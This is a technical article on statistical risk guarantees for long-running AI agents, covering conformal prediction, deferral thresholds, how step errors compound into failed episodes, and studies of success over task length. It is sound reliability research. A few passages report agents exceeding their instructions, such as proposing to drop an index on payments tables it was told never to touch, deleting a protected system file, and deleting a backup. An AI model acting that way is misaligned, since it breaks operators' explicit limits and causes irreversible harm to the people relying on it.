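# Risk guarantees for single decisions and for whole episodes of long-running AI agents

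## Decisions, episodes and what a risk guarantee covers

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works on a task by taking a sequence of actions. For example, it runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. Each action is called a step, or decision. A complete run on a task is an episode (many papers write "trajectory"), and the number of steps in it is its horizon, T. Because agents make mistakes, developers often let them defer at any step, which means handing the decision to a person or another supervisor, called the mentor. Choosing between acting and asking the mentor also counts as a step.

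A risk guarantee is a mathematical result that, under stated assumptions, the probability of a failure or the average loss from failures stays below a level the developer chose beforehand. Statistical methods that give such guarantees for single predictions also work for an agent's single decisions, without any assumptions about the model inside the agent. But the person using the agent mostly cares about the whole episode. If an agent uses 1,000 commands to move a company's records to a new server and one of them deletes the only backup, the other 999 don't make up for the loss, however good they are.

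Suppose an agent has 1,000 actions to perform per episode, may defer any of them, and must fail in at most 1% of its episodes. An episode fails if it contains at least one failure of the kind the developer wants to prevent, such as an irreversible deletion. The agent could meet this target by deferring all 1,000 decisions to a mentor who never errs, but it would then be useless. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) makes the same point about prediction, where a method that always returns every possible answer is never wrong. The difficulty is to keep failures to 1% of episodes while the agent still does most of the work itself.

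### Four readings of "1% risk"

A developer who claims "1% risk" for an agent may mean any of four quantities. The step error rate is the probability that a given step fails. The long-run average error is the share of failed steps in a long record, wherever the failures occur. The episode failure rate is the probability that an episode contains at least one failure. The deployment failure rate is the probability that at least one episode fails over the whole time an operator runs the agent.

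Suppose an operator runs an agent for 100 independent episodes of ten steps each. Three patterns of failure show how risk per decision differs from risk per episode.

| Pattern of failure | Step error rate | Long-run average error | Episode failure rate | Deployment failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step fails independently with probability 1% | 1% | 1% | 9.6% | over 99.99% |
| With probability 1% the agent misreads the task, and then every step of the episode fails | 1% | 1% | 1% | 63% |
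| Only the last step can fail, with probability 10% | 0% at nine steps, 10% at the last | 1% | 10% | over 99.99% |

The long-run average is 1% in every row, whether the agent ruins one episode in a hundred or one in ten. The range of possible episode failure rates widens as episodes get longer. At 1,000 steps per episode, a 1% average means ten failures per episode on average. The episode failure rate can then be anywhere from 1%, if all the failures fall in one episode out of every hundred, to 100%, if every episode has ten. The union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities, gives no useful limit here because the sum is 10 and a probability can never exceed 1.

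If each episode has a 1% chance of failure, a deployment of 100 independent episodes has a 63% chance of at least one failed episode. To reduce that chance to 1%, an operator needs an episode failure rate of about one in 10,000.

Some of these distinctions already appear in work on prediction. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) sets separate targets for each individual test case and for the share of correct results over a batch of test cases. *PASC* (2026), which deals with multi-stage language-model pipelines, aims for joint coverage across the stages, which corresponds to a successful episode. But the standard guarantee, which an agent's developer is most likely to have, concerns a single new case.

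### Calibrating the threshold for deferral

The simplest deferral rule compares the agent's confidence with a threshold. The model's reported confidence is a poor basis for choosing the threshold, because decisions reported with 95% confidence are not necessarily right 95% of the time. The developer therefore needs a calibration set, a collection of past cases with known outcomes, to measure the error rate at each threshold.

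Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s on, does this with a guarantee. It turns any model's scores into sets of answers that contain the right answer at a chosen rate. In the widely used split version, the calibration cases are not used to train the model. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) presents this version as a short recipe. For an agent's decisions, the recipe is as follows.

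1. Collect n past decisions for which someone has established the right action.
2. Give each decision a score that is high when the model did badly. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model assigned to the right action.
3. Choose the error rate α to tolerate. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the score at position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold, q̂.
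4. At a new decision, work out for each candidate action the score it would have if it were the right one, and keep the actions whose score is at most q̂. The actions that remain form the prediction set.

With n = 99 and α = 0.05, the position is ⌈100 × 0.95⌉ = 95, so q̂ is the 95th smallest of the 99 scores. If q̂ is 0.83, the prediction set contains every action to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.17. If the model's probabilities for three candidate actions are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, the set contains only the first action, and the agent takes it. If they are 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, the set contains the first two, and the agent defers.

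This works because the score of the new decision's right action, when ranked with the 99 calibration scores, is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places. This assumes that nothing sets the new decision apart from the old ones and that no two scores tie. The score is at or below q̂ exactly when it holds one of the lowest 95 places, which happens with probability 95%. This probability does not depend on the quality of the model, but a bad model produces large prediction sets, so the agent defers very often.

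*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies this rule in a system called KnowNo. A language model proposes several next steps for a robot and chooses among them in a multiple-choice format. If someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal, the prediction set should contain both options, so the robot asks for help. If the person who answers always picks the right option when it is in the set, the robot fails only when the set lacks that option, so the guarantee on sets also covers completing single-step tasks. In simulated and physical experiments, the method needed 10 to 24% less human help than the baselines. For multi-step tasks, Ren and colleagues calibrated on complete episodes instead.

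### Conformal risk control

Sometimes a developer wants to bound something other than the chance that a set misses the right answer. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to the expected value of any bounded loss, provided that the loss never rises as the system becomes more cautious. For a deferring agent, let λ be the confidence below which it defers, and let the loss $L_i(\lambda)$ be 1 if the agent would have acted on calibration case i by itself and got it wrong, and 0 otherwise. The developer picks the smallest λ for which

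$$\frac{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda)}{n+1} \le \alpha .$$

The expected loss on a new case is then at most α. If losses can be as large as B instead of 1, B replaces the 1 in the numerator. With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.05, the losses can sum to at most four, so the developer lowers the threshold as far as possible while the agent makes no more than four unaided mistakes on the calibration set. The earlier calculation gives the same limit, because the 95th smallest of 99 scores has four scores above it. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that split conformal prediction is a special case of their rule.

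The extra 1 is the largest possible loss, used in place of the new case's unknown loss. To prove the bound, suppose a developer could see all n+1 losses, including the new one, and chose the smallest λ at which their average is at most α. That choice does not depend on the order of the cases, so if the new case is equally likely to be any of the n+1, its expected loss equals the average, which is at most α. A real developer sees only n losses and uses 1 for the missing one. The resulting λ is at least as cautious as the one chosen with all n+1 losses, and since more caution never raises the loss, the bound still holds.

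The loss defined above satisfies the last clause, because raising λ can turn an action into a deferral but never the reverse. The error rate among the decisions that the agent takes by itself does not satisfy it, because that rate can rise as the agent becomes more cautious. For example, an agent that acts on 100 cases and gets five wrong has an error rate of 5% on its own actions. If a higher λ makes it act on only 20 cases and it gets four wrong, the rate rises to 20%, although it makes fewer mistakes. For losses that can rise as well as fall when λ increases, Angelopoulos and colleagues construct examples in which the rule's expected loss is arbitrarily close to the maximum.

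Later work loosens the requirement that the loss never rise as the system becomes more cautious. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two steps. The first shows that such a loss makes the calibration procedure stable, meaning that its output does not depend too much on any one case. The second shows that stability gives control of the risk. A developer who can establish stability in some other way can skip the first step. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, also rely on a form of stability. They apply their version to medical question answering, where they bound the share of false claims, a loss that the 2022 rule cannot handle.

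### Exchangeability

Both methods need the past and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability is the same in any order. The new case is then equally likely to hold any place among the old ones. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook draft by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), points out that exchangeability is weaker than independence. If a developer shuffles 1,100 decisions from finished work, calibrates on 1,000 and tests on the other 100, the cases are exchangeable even if the original 1,100 were a strange collection, because the shuffle makes every order equally likely.

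Exchangeability fails when the new cases come from a different population than the calibration cases. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a model that predicts diseases from MRI scans. Its developers calibrate it on equal numbers of infants and adults, but hospitals then use it on patients of whom only 5% are infants. Infants are now much rarer among the new cases than among the calibration cases, so the proof of the 95% figure no longer applies, even if the model and the procedure are unchanged. Steps within one episode are a harder case still, as Ren and colleagues note, because what the robot does at one step influences what it observes at the next.

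### What "marginal" averages over

Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over both cases and calibration sets, and both averages can be misleading.

A guarantee that holds on average over cases can hide failures on some kinds of case. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. A method whose sets always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B has 90% coverage. An agent could similarly be flawless on routine file edits and very unreliable on database changes. If the developer can name the kinds of case in advance, they can fix this by calibrating separately on each kind. But no useful method can guarantee the rate for every single input. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove in their textbook that, when inputs never repeat exactly, any method with such a guarantee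 for all possible distributions is no more informative than one that ignores the data and returns, at random, either every answer or none.

The decisions that the agent keeps rather than defers are one such group. Suppose the guarantee limits failures to 5% over all decisions and the agent defers nine in ten. Out of 1,000 decisions, it takes 100 itself. The guarantee allows 50 failures, and all of them could be among those 100, so the agent could be wrong half the time when it acts unaided. In the textbook's section on selected cases, Angelopoulos and colleagues compute the threshold only from calibration cases that the same selection rule would have picked, which restores the guaranteed rate for the selected cases.

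The average over calibration sets is easier to overlook. In the example with 99 scores, 95% is the success rate over many repetitions, each with a fresh calibration set. In practice, a developer draws one set, chooses one threshold and uses it for months. If that set happens to contain too many easy cases, the threshold is too lax for as long as it is used. If the cases are independent draws from one distribution (exchangeability alone is not enough), the threshold's true coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters n+1−l and l, where l is (n+1)α rounded down. For n = 99 and α = 0.05, the coverage has a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. The true error rate is above 5% in 44% of calibration sets and above 8% in roughly one in ten.

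Larger calibration sets narrow the spread. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 cases, which at a target of 90% typically puts the true coverage between 88% and 92%. In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos and colleagues found a similar spread with 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10% on missed tumour pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share of tumour pixels missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, part of which comes from the limited number of test images.

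A developer can also get a guarantee for their particular calibration set by choosing a stricter threshold, though this leads to more deferral. With 99 independent cases, taking the 98th smallest score instead of the 95th keeps the true error rate at or below 5% in about 96% of calibration sets, and taking the largest does so in more than 99%. Ren and colleagues used this approach with 400 calibration cases, setting the threshold so that the desired rate holds with 99% probability over the draw of the set. *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (2025) instead gives a bound on the expected loss that depends on the particular losses in the calibration set.

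Suppose the developer of the 1,000-step agent draws the calibration decisions independently, sets a separate threshold for each kind of decision, and makes the thresholds strict enough to hold for the calibration set in hand. The developer then has a bound on the probability that one decision, drawn in the same way as the calibration decisions, goes wrong. But the target concerns 1,000 decisions in a row, most of which arise from what the agent did earlier in the same episode. When does a guarantee on each decision imply anything about the episode?

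## How step errors add up to failed episodes

The union bound gives an upper limit on an episode's risk using only the step error rates. The chain rule gives the exact risk, but it requires each step's error rate given everything that happened earlier in the episode.

Let $p_t$ be the step error rate at step t, and let N be the number of failed steps in an episode. The expected value of N is the sum of the $p_t$, because expected values add up whether or not the steps influence one another. Now score each episode 1 if it contains a failure and 0 if it doesn't. This score is never larger than N, so its average can't be larger than the average of N:

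$$P(\text{episode fails}) = P(N \ge 1) \le E[N] = \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t .$$

The union bound assumes nothing about how the steps depend on one another, and it is exact only if no episode contains more than one failure.

For the chain rule, let $h_t$ be the probability that step t fails given that all earlier steps succeeded. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail, calls this the hazard. A clean episode has to get past every step in turn, so

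$$P(\text{no failure}) = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_T).$$

This also holds for any kind of dependence. However, $h_t$ can differ from $p_t$, because the step error rate $p_t$ covers all episodes, including those that already contain an error, while the hazard $h_t$ covers only those with no errors so far. If the steps are independent, $h_t = p_t$. If the rate is also the same at every step, the product becomes $(1-p)^T$, the geometric formula that most discussions of agent reliability start from.

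### A thousand steps at 0.1%

If the 1,000-step agent has a step error rate of 0.1%, it makes one error per episode on average. The union bound on its episode failure rate is then 100%, which is uninformative. If the errors are independent, the chance of an episode without errors is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so about 63% of episodes fail.

Dependence between the errors can push the episode failure rate far above or below 63%. If every task contains exactly one trap, at a random place among the 1,000 steps, and the agent always falls into it, each step fails 0.1% of the time and every episode fails. If the agent instead works on the wrong server by mistake for all 1,000 steps of one episode in 1,000, and makes no other errors, each step still fails 0.1% of the time, but only 0.1% of episodes fail.

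The episode failure rate equals the expected number of failures per episode divided by the average number of failures in a failed episode. The expected number is 1 here, so the rate depends only on how strongly the failures cluster.

| How the agent's errors fall | Failures per failed episode | Episode failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never two in one episode | 1 | 100% |
| Independently | 1.6 | 63% |
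| In clusters of 10 | 10 | 10% |
| In clusters of 100 | 100 | 1% |
| All in the same episodes | 1,000 | 0.1% |

With a step error rate of 0.1%, the agent would meet the 1% target only if its errors were concentrated in bad episodes with 100 errors each. A developer who knows only the step error rate can therefore conclude only that the episode failure rate is between 0.1% and 100%, a range too wide to be useful.

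Positive correlation between errors lowers the episode failure rate if the step error rates stay the same. For two steps, the chance that both succeed is $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$ plus the covariance of the two failures. If each step fails 10% of the time, 81% of episodes succeed when the steps are independent, and 90% succeed when the steps always fail together. An agent that stays confused after its first mistake makes more errors, but the later ones occur in an episode that has already failed, so they raise the step error rate without changing the episode failure rate.

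Proving that step errors are independent would barely help the developer, because independence and the union bound give nearly the same result when the target is low. Splitting the 1% evenly under the union bound allows each step a failure rate of 0.001%, and independence raises that only to 0.001005%. Only clustered errors would allow the agent a much higher step error rate, and the developer would need evidence of clustering.

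### Errors that the agent can repair

Agents can recover from many errors, although we have assumed so far that every error ends the episode. For example, if an agent makes a typing mistake in a line of code, the test fails, and the agent reads the message and corrects the line. Other errors, such as deleting the only backup, can't be undone.

If every error has the same chance of repair, the rate of lasting errors is the error rate times the chance that an error goes unrepaired. An agent that errs at 1% of its steps and repairs 90% of its errors leaves a lasting error at 0.1% of steps. In a 1,000-step episode, it makes ten errors and repairs nine on average, but if errors are independent, it still fails in 63% of such episodes. To fail in only 1%, it would have to repair about 999 of every 1,000 errors.

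*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes errors that look repairable when they happen but later aren't. In one example, a command fails without an error message, the agent assumes it worked, and later commands build on a change that was never made. In another, an early database table leaves out the filter for deleted records, and every later analysis reuses the table and reports inflated results. The agent could have fixed either mistake within a step or two. In a third example, an agent migrating a database deletes the backup before it has finished copying the data, which it can't undo.

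The guarantee in the running example concerns irreversible failures, so its step error rate should count only errors that nobody can undo. A test suite that catches bad code doesn't lower that rate, but it greatly improves the success rates that researchers usually measure, because an agent that repairs its mistakes can still finish the task.

### The half-life model

The best-known measurements of how success falls with task length come from METR, a research organisation that gives agents mostly software tasks and hires skilled professionals to do the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the predicted success rate is 80%.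 Agents often take fewer actions than people on the same task, so an hour of task length doesn't correspond to a fixed number of steps.

The philosopher Toby Ord offered a very simple account of these data in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. This is the chain rule with a constant hazard, and it makes success decay in the way that a radioactive sample does:

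$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}} .$$

Here S(t) is the success rate on tasks of length t, and the 50% horizon $T_{50}$ is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord reasons that a long task consists of many subtasks and failing any of them fails the whole task. If so, current agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

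Under this model, the 50% horizon determines every other horizon. The 80% horizon is the $t$ at which $2^{-t/T_{50}} = 0.8$, which is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, and each further nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in the METR paper that Ord analysed, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. That ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to 0.32 given the noise. He judged by eye that his one-parameter curve fitted the six agents METR plotted about as well as METR's two-parameter curve, and he called for a formal comparison.

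### Testing the half-life against later models

Claude Opus 4.5 fits the constant-hazard model much worse. On METR's original task suite, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The ratio is 0.09, and a constant hazard would have put the 80% horizon at about 93 minutes.

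The gap also appears in Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its tracker in May 2026. METR reported only that the model's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Blockchain News, a weak secondary source, gives an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, which would make the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon at most 0.19. Mythos Preview could therefore be as far from the half-life model as Opus 4.5 or somewhat closer to it.

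Part of the gap comes from METR's curve-fitting. Its curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, so it predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. A few failures on easy tasks therefore flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon (METR, 2026). When METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. A term in METR's fitting procedure that penalised steep curves also flattened them until METR corrected it in March 2026, after publishing the Opus 4.5 figures.

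Errors in the task lengths also flatten the curve. If a task labelled 30 minutes takes four hours, an agent's failure on it is counted as a failure on a short task. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. For tasks that no person completed under timed conditions, METR relies on researchers' estimates, 80% of which fall within a factor of four. Its attempt to remove this noise raised the ratio for Opus 4.6 from about 0.10 to 0.17, still about half of 0.32, and METR warns that the correction is very uncertain.

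The rest of the gap probably arises because tasks that take people the same time are not equally hard for an agent. METR measured this directly for GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A mixture like this can produce the observed ratio even if the hazard is constant on every single task. Suppose that at every length a quarter of the tasks are hard for the agent, with a half-life of 15 minutes, and the others are easy, with a half-life of 8 hours. The success rate on tasks of length t, in minutes, is

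$$S(t) = 0.25 \cdot 2^{-t/15} + 0.75 \cdot 2^{-t/480} .$$

The success rate falls to 80% at about 25 minutes, because the agent has by then failed most of the hard tasks. It falls to 50% at 4 hours 41 minutes, because success on the easy tasks declines slowly. The ratio of the first time to the second is 0.09, about the same as for Opus 4.5. These numbers are only an example, and other mixtures would show the same effect.

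Repeated attempts at the same tasks give further evidence that some tasks are harder than others. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a result from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, where GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at retail tasks and passed eight attempts in a row on 25% of tasks. If each attempt had an independent 61% chance of success, GPT-4o would have passed all eight on only about 2% of tasks. Failures therefore cluster on certain tasks. An operator who could recognise those tasks beforehand could hand them to a person, and the agent would fail much less often on the rest.

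### Does an agent get safer as it goes on?

Hamilton (2026) tested whether the hazard is constant by fitting a Weibull curve, $S(t) = \exp(-(t/\lambda)^k)$, a standard tool of survival analysis that has one more parameter than Ord's curve. λ sets the scale. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If k is below 1, the hazard falls with length, and if it is above 1, the hazard rises. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model he tested. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models and about 0.37 for people.

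In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord wrote that he had probably been wrong to treat the hazard as constant. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a more flexible curve always fits at least as well, but k was significantly below 1 for every model, which means the hazard falls as a task goes on. With k at 0.6, which Ord takes as typical, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon. Agents do worse on short tasks than the half-life model predicts and better on long ones.

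A value of k below 1 is compatible with an agent whose risk per step stays level, or even rises, within each episode. It therefore doesn't establish Hamilton's more optimistic reading, that agents seem to improve over long runs instead of accumulating errors. METR's data record only whether an agent passed or failed each of many tasks of different lengths, not how its risk changed during a run. The mixture above also has a falling hazard when a single curve is fitted to all its tasks, even though no task ever becomes safer, because the agent's successes at longer lengths come increasingly from the easy tasks. Ord's first essay made the same point about people, whose success also falls more slowly than a constant hazard would predict. A group of people of different ability would show this even if each person had a constant hazard.

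The choice of curve matters most at the very high success rates that a safety guarantee needs. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic one and found that each fitted better for seven of the models. The two curves give nearly the same horizons at success rates between 20% and 80%, but at very high success rates their horizons differ by factors of ten to a hundred. Ord estimates that the Weibull 99% horizon is one twentieth of the logistic one, and concludes that nobody really knows the 99% horizons. METR doesn't report them. It says that it would need many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could then distort the result.

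To finish 99% of 1,000-step episodes, an agent needs a 50% horizon of about 69,000 steps if the hazard is constant, but about 1.2 million steps if failures follow a Weibull curve with k at 0.6. A developer who measured a 50% horizon of 100,000 steps would conclude that the agent meets the target under the first assumption and misses it badly under the second.

### Where success falls faster or slower than independence predicts

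Three studies from 2026 varied task length directly, and Khanal and colleagues covered the widest range of work. They built 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them into four groups, from short to very long, by the time a person would need (under 5 minutes to over 2 hours). Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times under each of two setups, producing 23,392 completed episodes. In the standard setup, where the model alternates between reasoning and acting, the average success rate was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium, 50.5% on long and 52.1% on very long.

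Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability decays faster than the geometric formula predicts. They treat a medium task as twice as long as a short one and a long task as four times as long, so the formula predicts a model's success rate on medium tasks by squaring its short-task rate, and on long tasks by raising that rate to the fourth power. For example, Mistral Nemo succeeded on 53.5% of short tasks and 12.1% of medium ones, compared with a predicted 28.6%. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of long ones, compared with a predicted 33.0%.

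The other models don't bear out the general claim. Applying the same calculation to all ten gives the following for long tasks.

| Model | Short tasks | Long tasks, predicted | Long tasks, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 81.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 42.6% | 44.4% |
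| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 31.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

Only GLM-4.5 Air and Qwen3 30B fall below the prediction, and GLM-4.5 Air does so by less than its margin of error. On medium tasks, however, five of the weaker models fall short of it by more than a percentage point. The average success rate rises slightly from long to very long tasks, which is impossible under any geometric formula.

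Khanal and colleagues explain faster decay by positive correlation between errors, and a bound in their appendix implies that correlated errors make a clean episode less likely than independent ones do. For a fixed step error rate, positive correlation actually makes a clean episode more likely. In the example of the agent that goes to the wrong server once in 1,000 episodes, errors are as correlated as they can be, and 99.9% of episodes are clean, compared with 37% if errors were independent. Their evidence from early failures also fits a simpler and more likely explanation, which is that longer tasks start with something harder. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's episodes that ended before it completed the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones, and an agent that fails that early hasn't accumulated small errors over a long run.

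Tasks that take people the same amount of time can require different numbers of steps from an agent. Document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, whereas software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. Khanal and colleagues measured partial success as the weighted share of subtasks that an agent completed. From short tasks to very long ones, this score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

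They recommend splitting long tasks into short segments, and estimate that this would gain DeepSeek V3 13 percentage points on very long tasks. The product rule doesn't support that estimate. If four segments must all succeed and each does so 92.9% of the time, the whole task succeeds 74% of the time, which is lower than the 79.8% that DeepSeek V3 achieved without splitting. The gain would have to come from checking. If someone inspects each segment and the agent may repeat a failed one once, all four succeed about 98% of the time. Repeating a segment doesn't help if the first attempt did irreversible damage, such as deleting the backup.

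Wang and colleagues found that success held up or fell gently as tasks grew longer, then dropped sharply past a certain length. They collected over 3,100 runs of GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on more than 700 tasks in four settings (websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots), lengthening tasks either by inserting necessary steps or by joining several independent tasks into one. Web tasks collapsed after very little lengthening and robot tasks declined steeply almost from the start, while operating-system and database tasks held out longer. Geometric decay, by contrast, removes the same proportion of successes with every added step, so most of the losses come early. A gentle decline followed by a sharp drop means that the hazard is low at first and then rises.

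Their analysis of the failures suggests why. Some agents made planning mistakes that spread through later steps, and others forgot instructions. One agent was told never to touch a company's payments data, but in a later cleanup step it proposed dropping an index on the payments tables, even though the instruction was still in the text the model could read. Such failures are rare in short tasks. Wang and colleagues used a language model to sort the failures into seven types and checked its labels against a person's on only 40 runs, so the reported share of each type is rough.

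The sharpest drop in success comes from a much more artificial test. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) analysed 10,664 runs of nine models on four kinds of synthetic task. In three of the tasks, the model follows a sequence of instructions, for example by tracking account balances, and must report the right result at the end. In the fourth, the agent uses a tool to follow a hidden chain to a target, and it learns each link only by inspecting the one before. Mittal compared a geometric curve, a threshold and a straight line for each of the 36 combinations of model and task, and the geometric curve fitted best in 28.

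On the hidden chain, however, several models do far worse than a geometric curve would predict. If each link fails independently with the same probability, the success rate at 16 links should be the square of the rate at eight, because a chain of 16 is like two chains of eight.

| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links, predicted | 16 links, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
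| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

All the rates are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 runs for each entry, so small differences could be chance. The drop from 0.87 to 0.13 is too large to be chance. GPT-4o-mini matches the prediction at 16 links, but only because its success rate had already collapsed between four and eight. All nine models are well behind the current frontier, so the lengths at which they fail are a poor guide to today's agents. The shape of the decline may still be informative, because every chain of a given length is about equally hard. With few easy tasks to raise the average, it is easier to see when an agent gets worse during a run. In collections of varied tasks like METR's, mixed difficulty can hide this.

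Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and takes this as evidence of a rising hazard. But accuracy would also fall with a constant hazard, because Mittal finds that agents rarely recover from an error. If a wrong balance isn't repaired, every later balance is wrong too. Measuring the hazard would require looking only at runs that were still correct before each step.

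Mittal's projections for longer tasks are wrong by the paper's own formula. The paper gives an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects success rates of 0.42 at 8 steps and 0.24 at 100. But 0.61 to the power of 8 is about 0.02, and at 100 steps the result is practically zero. A success rate of 0.42 over 8 steps would need a reliability of about 0.90 per step, and 0.24 over 100 steps would need about 0.986, so no single per-step reliability gives both projections.

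Mittal found that performance declined at about the same rate whether a model received all the instructions in a single prompt or one per turn, though it started lower with the single prompt. Shortening the history the model could read made the decline steeper. The number of dependent operations therefore seems to matter more than the length of the text. Khanal and colleagues gave agents a notebook for recording observations, and on the longer tasks it helped none of the ten models and hurt six.

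### Unfinished tasks and harmful actions

METR and the three studies of task length all count unfinished or incorrect tasks, but the guarantee for the 1,000-step agent concerns harmful actions. Khanal and colleagues stopped an episode when the agent repeated the same call three times within six steps or used too much text. Mittal found that 21% of runs contained output that the software couldn't read as an action. An agent that fails in these ways may well have harmed nothing. An agent can also cause harm, such as deleting a file that no check covers, and still pass every automatic check on the finished work. Wang and colleagues' examples include an agent that deleted a system file its instructions told it to leave alone.

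A success rate of 80% doesn't imply a harm rate near 20%. The harm rate can exceed 20%, because harmful actions can also occur in successful episodes. A more capable agent may also have more opportunities to cause harm, since an agent that gives up at step 20 never reaches the database commands at step 800.

The shapes of the curves may not carry over to harmful actions either. Agents might delete things mainly in a few misread tasks, in which case the failures would cluster and the episode failure rate would be far below what independence predicts. They might also delete things mainly late in long runs, after losing sight of an instruction, and then a step error rate measured on short runs would be too low. Data on unfinished tasks can't show which pattern holds. A developer who doesn't know how harmful actions are distributed can still use the union bound, which holds for every pattern,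 provided the step error rates describe the steps the agent will actually meet.

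## Dividing an error budget among the steps

A developer can also use the union bound in reverse, to turn a target for the episode into targets for its steps. The 1,000-step agent's error budget is the 1% of episodes in which it may fail. The developer divides this budget among the steps and calibrates each step to keep its error rate within its share, which keeps the episode failure rate at or below 1%. The simplest division gives every step the same share, here 0.001%, or one error in 100,000 decisions. Statisticians call this equal division a Bonferroni correction and use it to limit the chance of any false positive when they run many tests at once.

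A guarantee conditional on earlier success, like proof of independence, barely improves the 1% limit on the episode failure rate. If each of 1,000 steps fails with probability at most 0.00001 given that all earlier steps succeeded, the chain rule limits the episode failure rate to $1-(1-0.00001)^{1000}$, or 0.995%. Li (2026) proves both limits in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* for any chain of decisions whose error rates have known limits. Ordinary split conformal prediction supports only the 1% limit, because it controls each step's overall error rate and not its hazard, the error rate given earlier success.

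### How many calibration cases a small share needs

Small shares are expensive to calibrate. If n is too small for an error rate a, the threshold's position ⌈(n+1)(1−a)⌉ is n+1, and no such score exists. The threshold then has to be infinite, so every prediction set contains every action and the agent defers every decision. The position is at most n only if

$$(n+1)(1-a) \le n, \quad\text{that is,}\quad n \ge \frac{1}{a} - 1 .$$

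For a = 0.00001, the developer needs at least 99,999 past decisions for which someone has established the right action. Conformal risk control requires the same number, because the extra 1 in its numerator, divided by n+1, exceeds a until n+1 reaches 100,000. When a developer splits an episode budget α equally over T steps, the minimum number of cases is T/α − 1, so a ten-step agent with the same 1% budget requires only 999.

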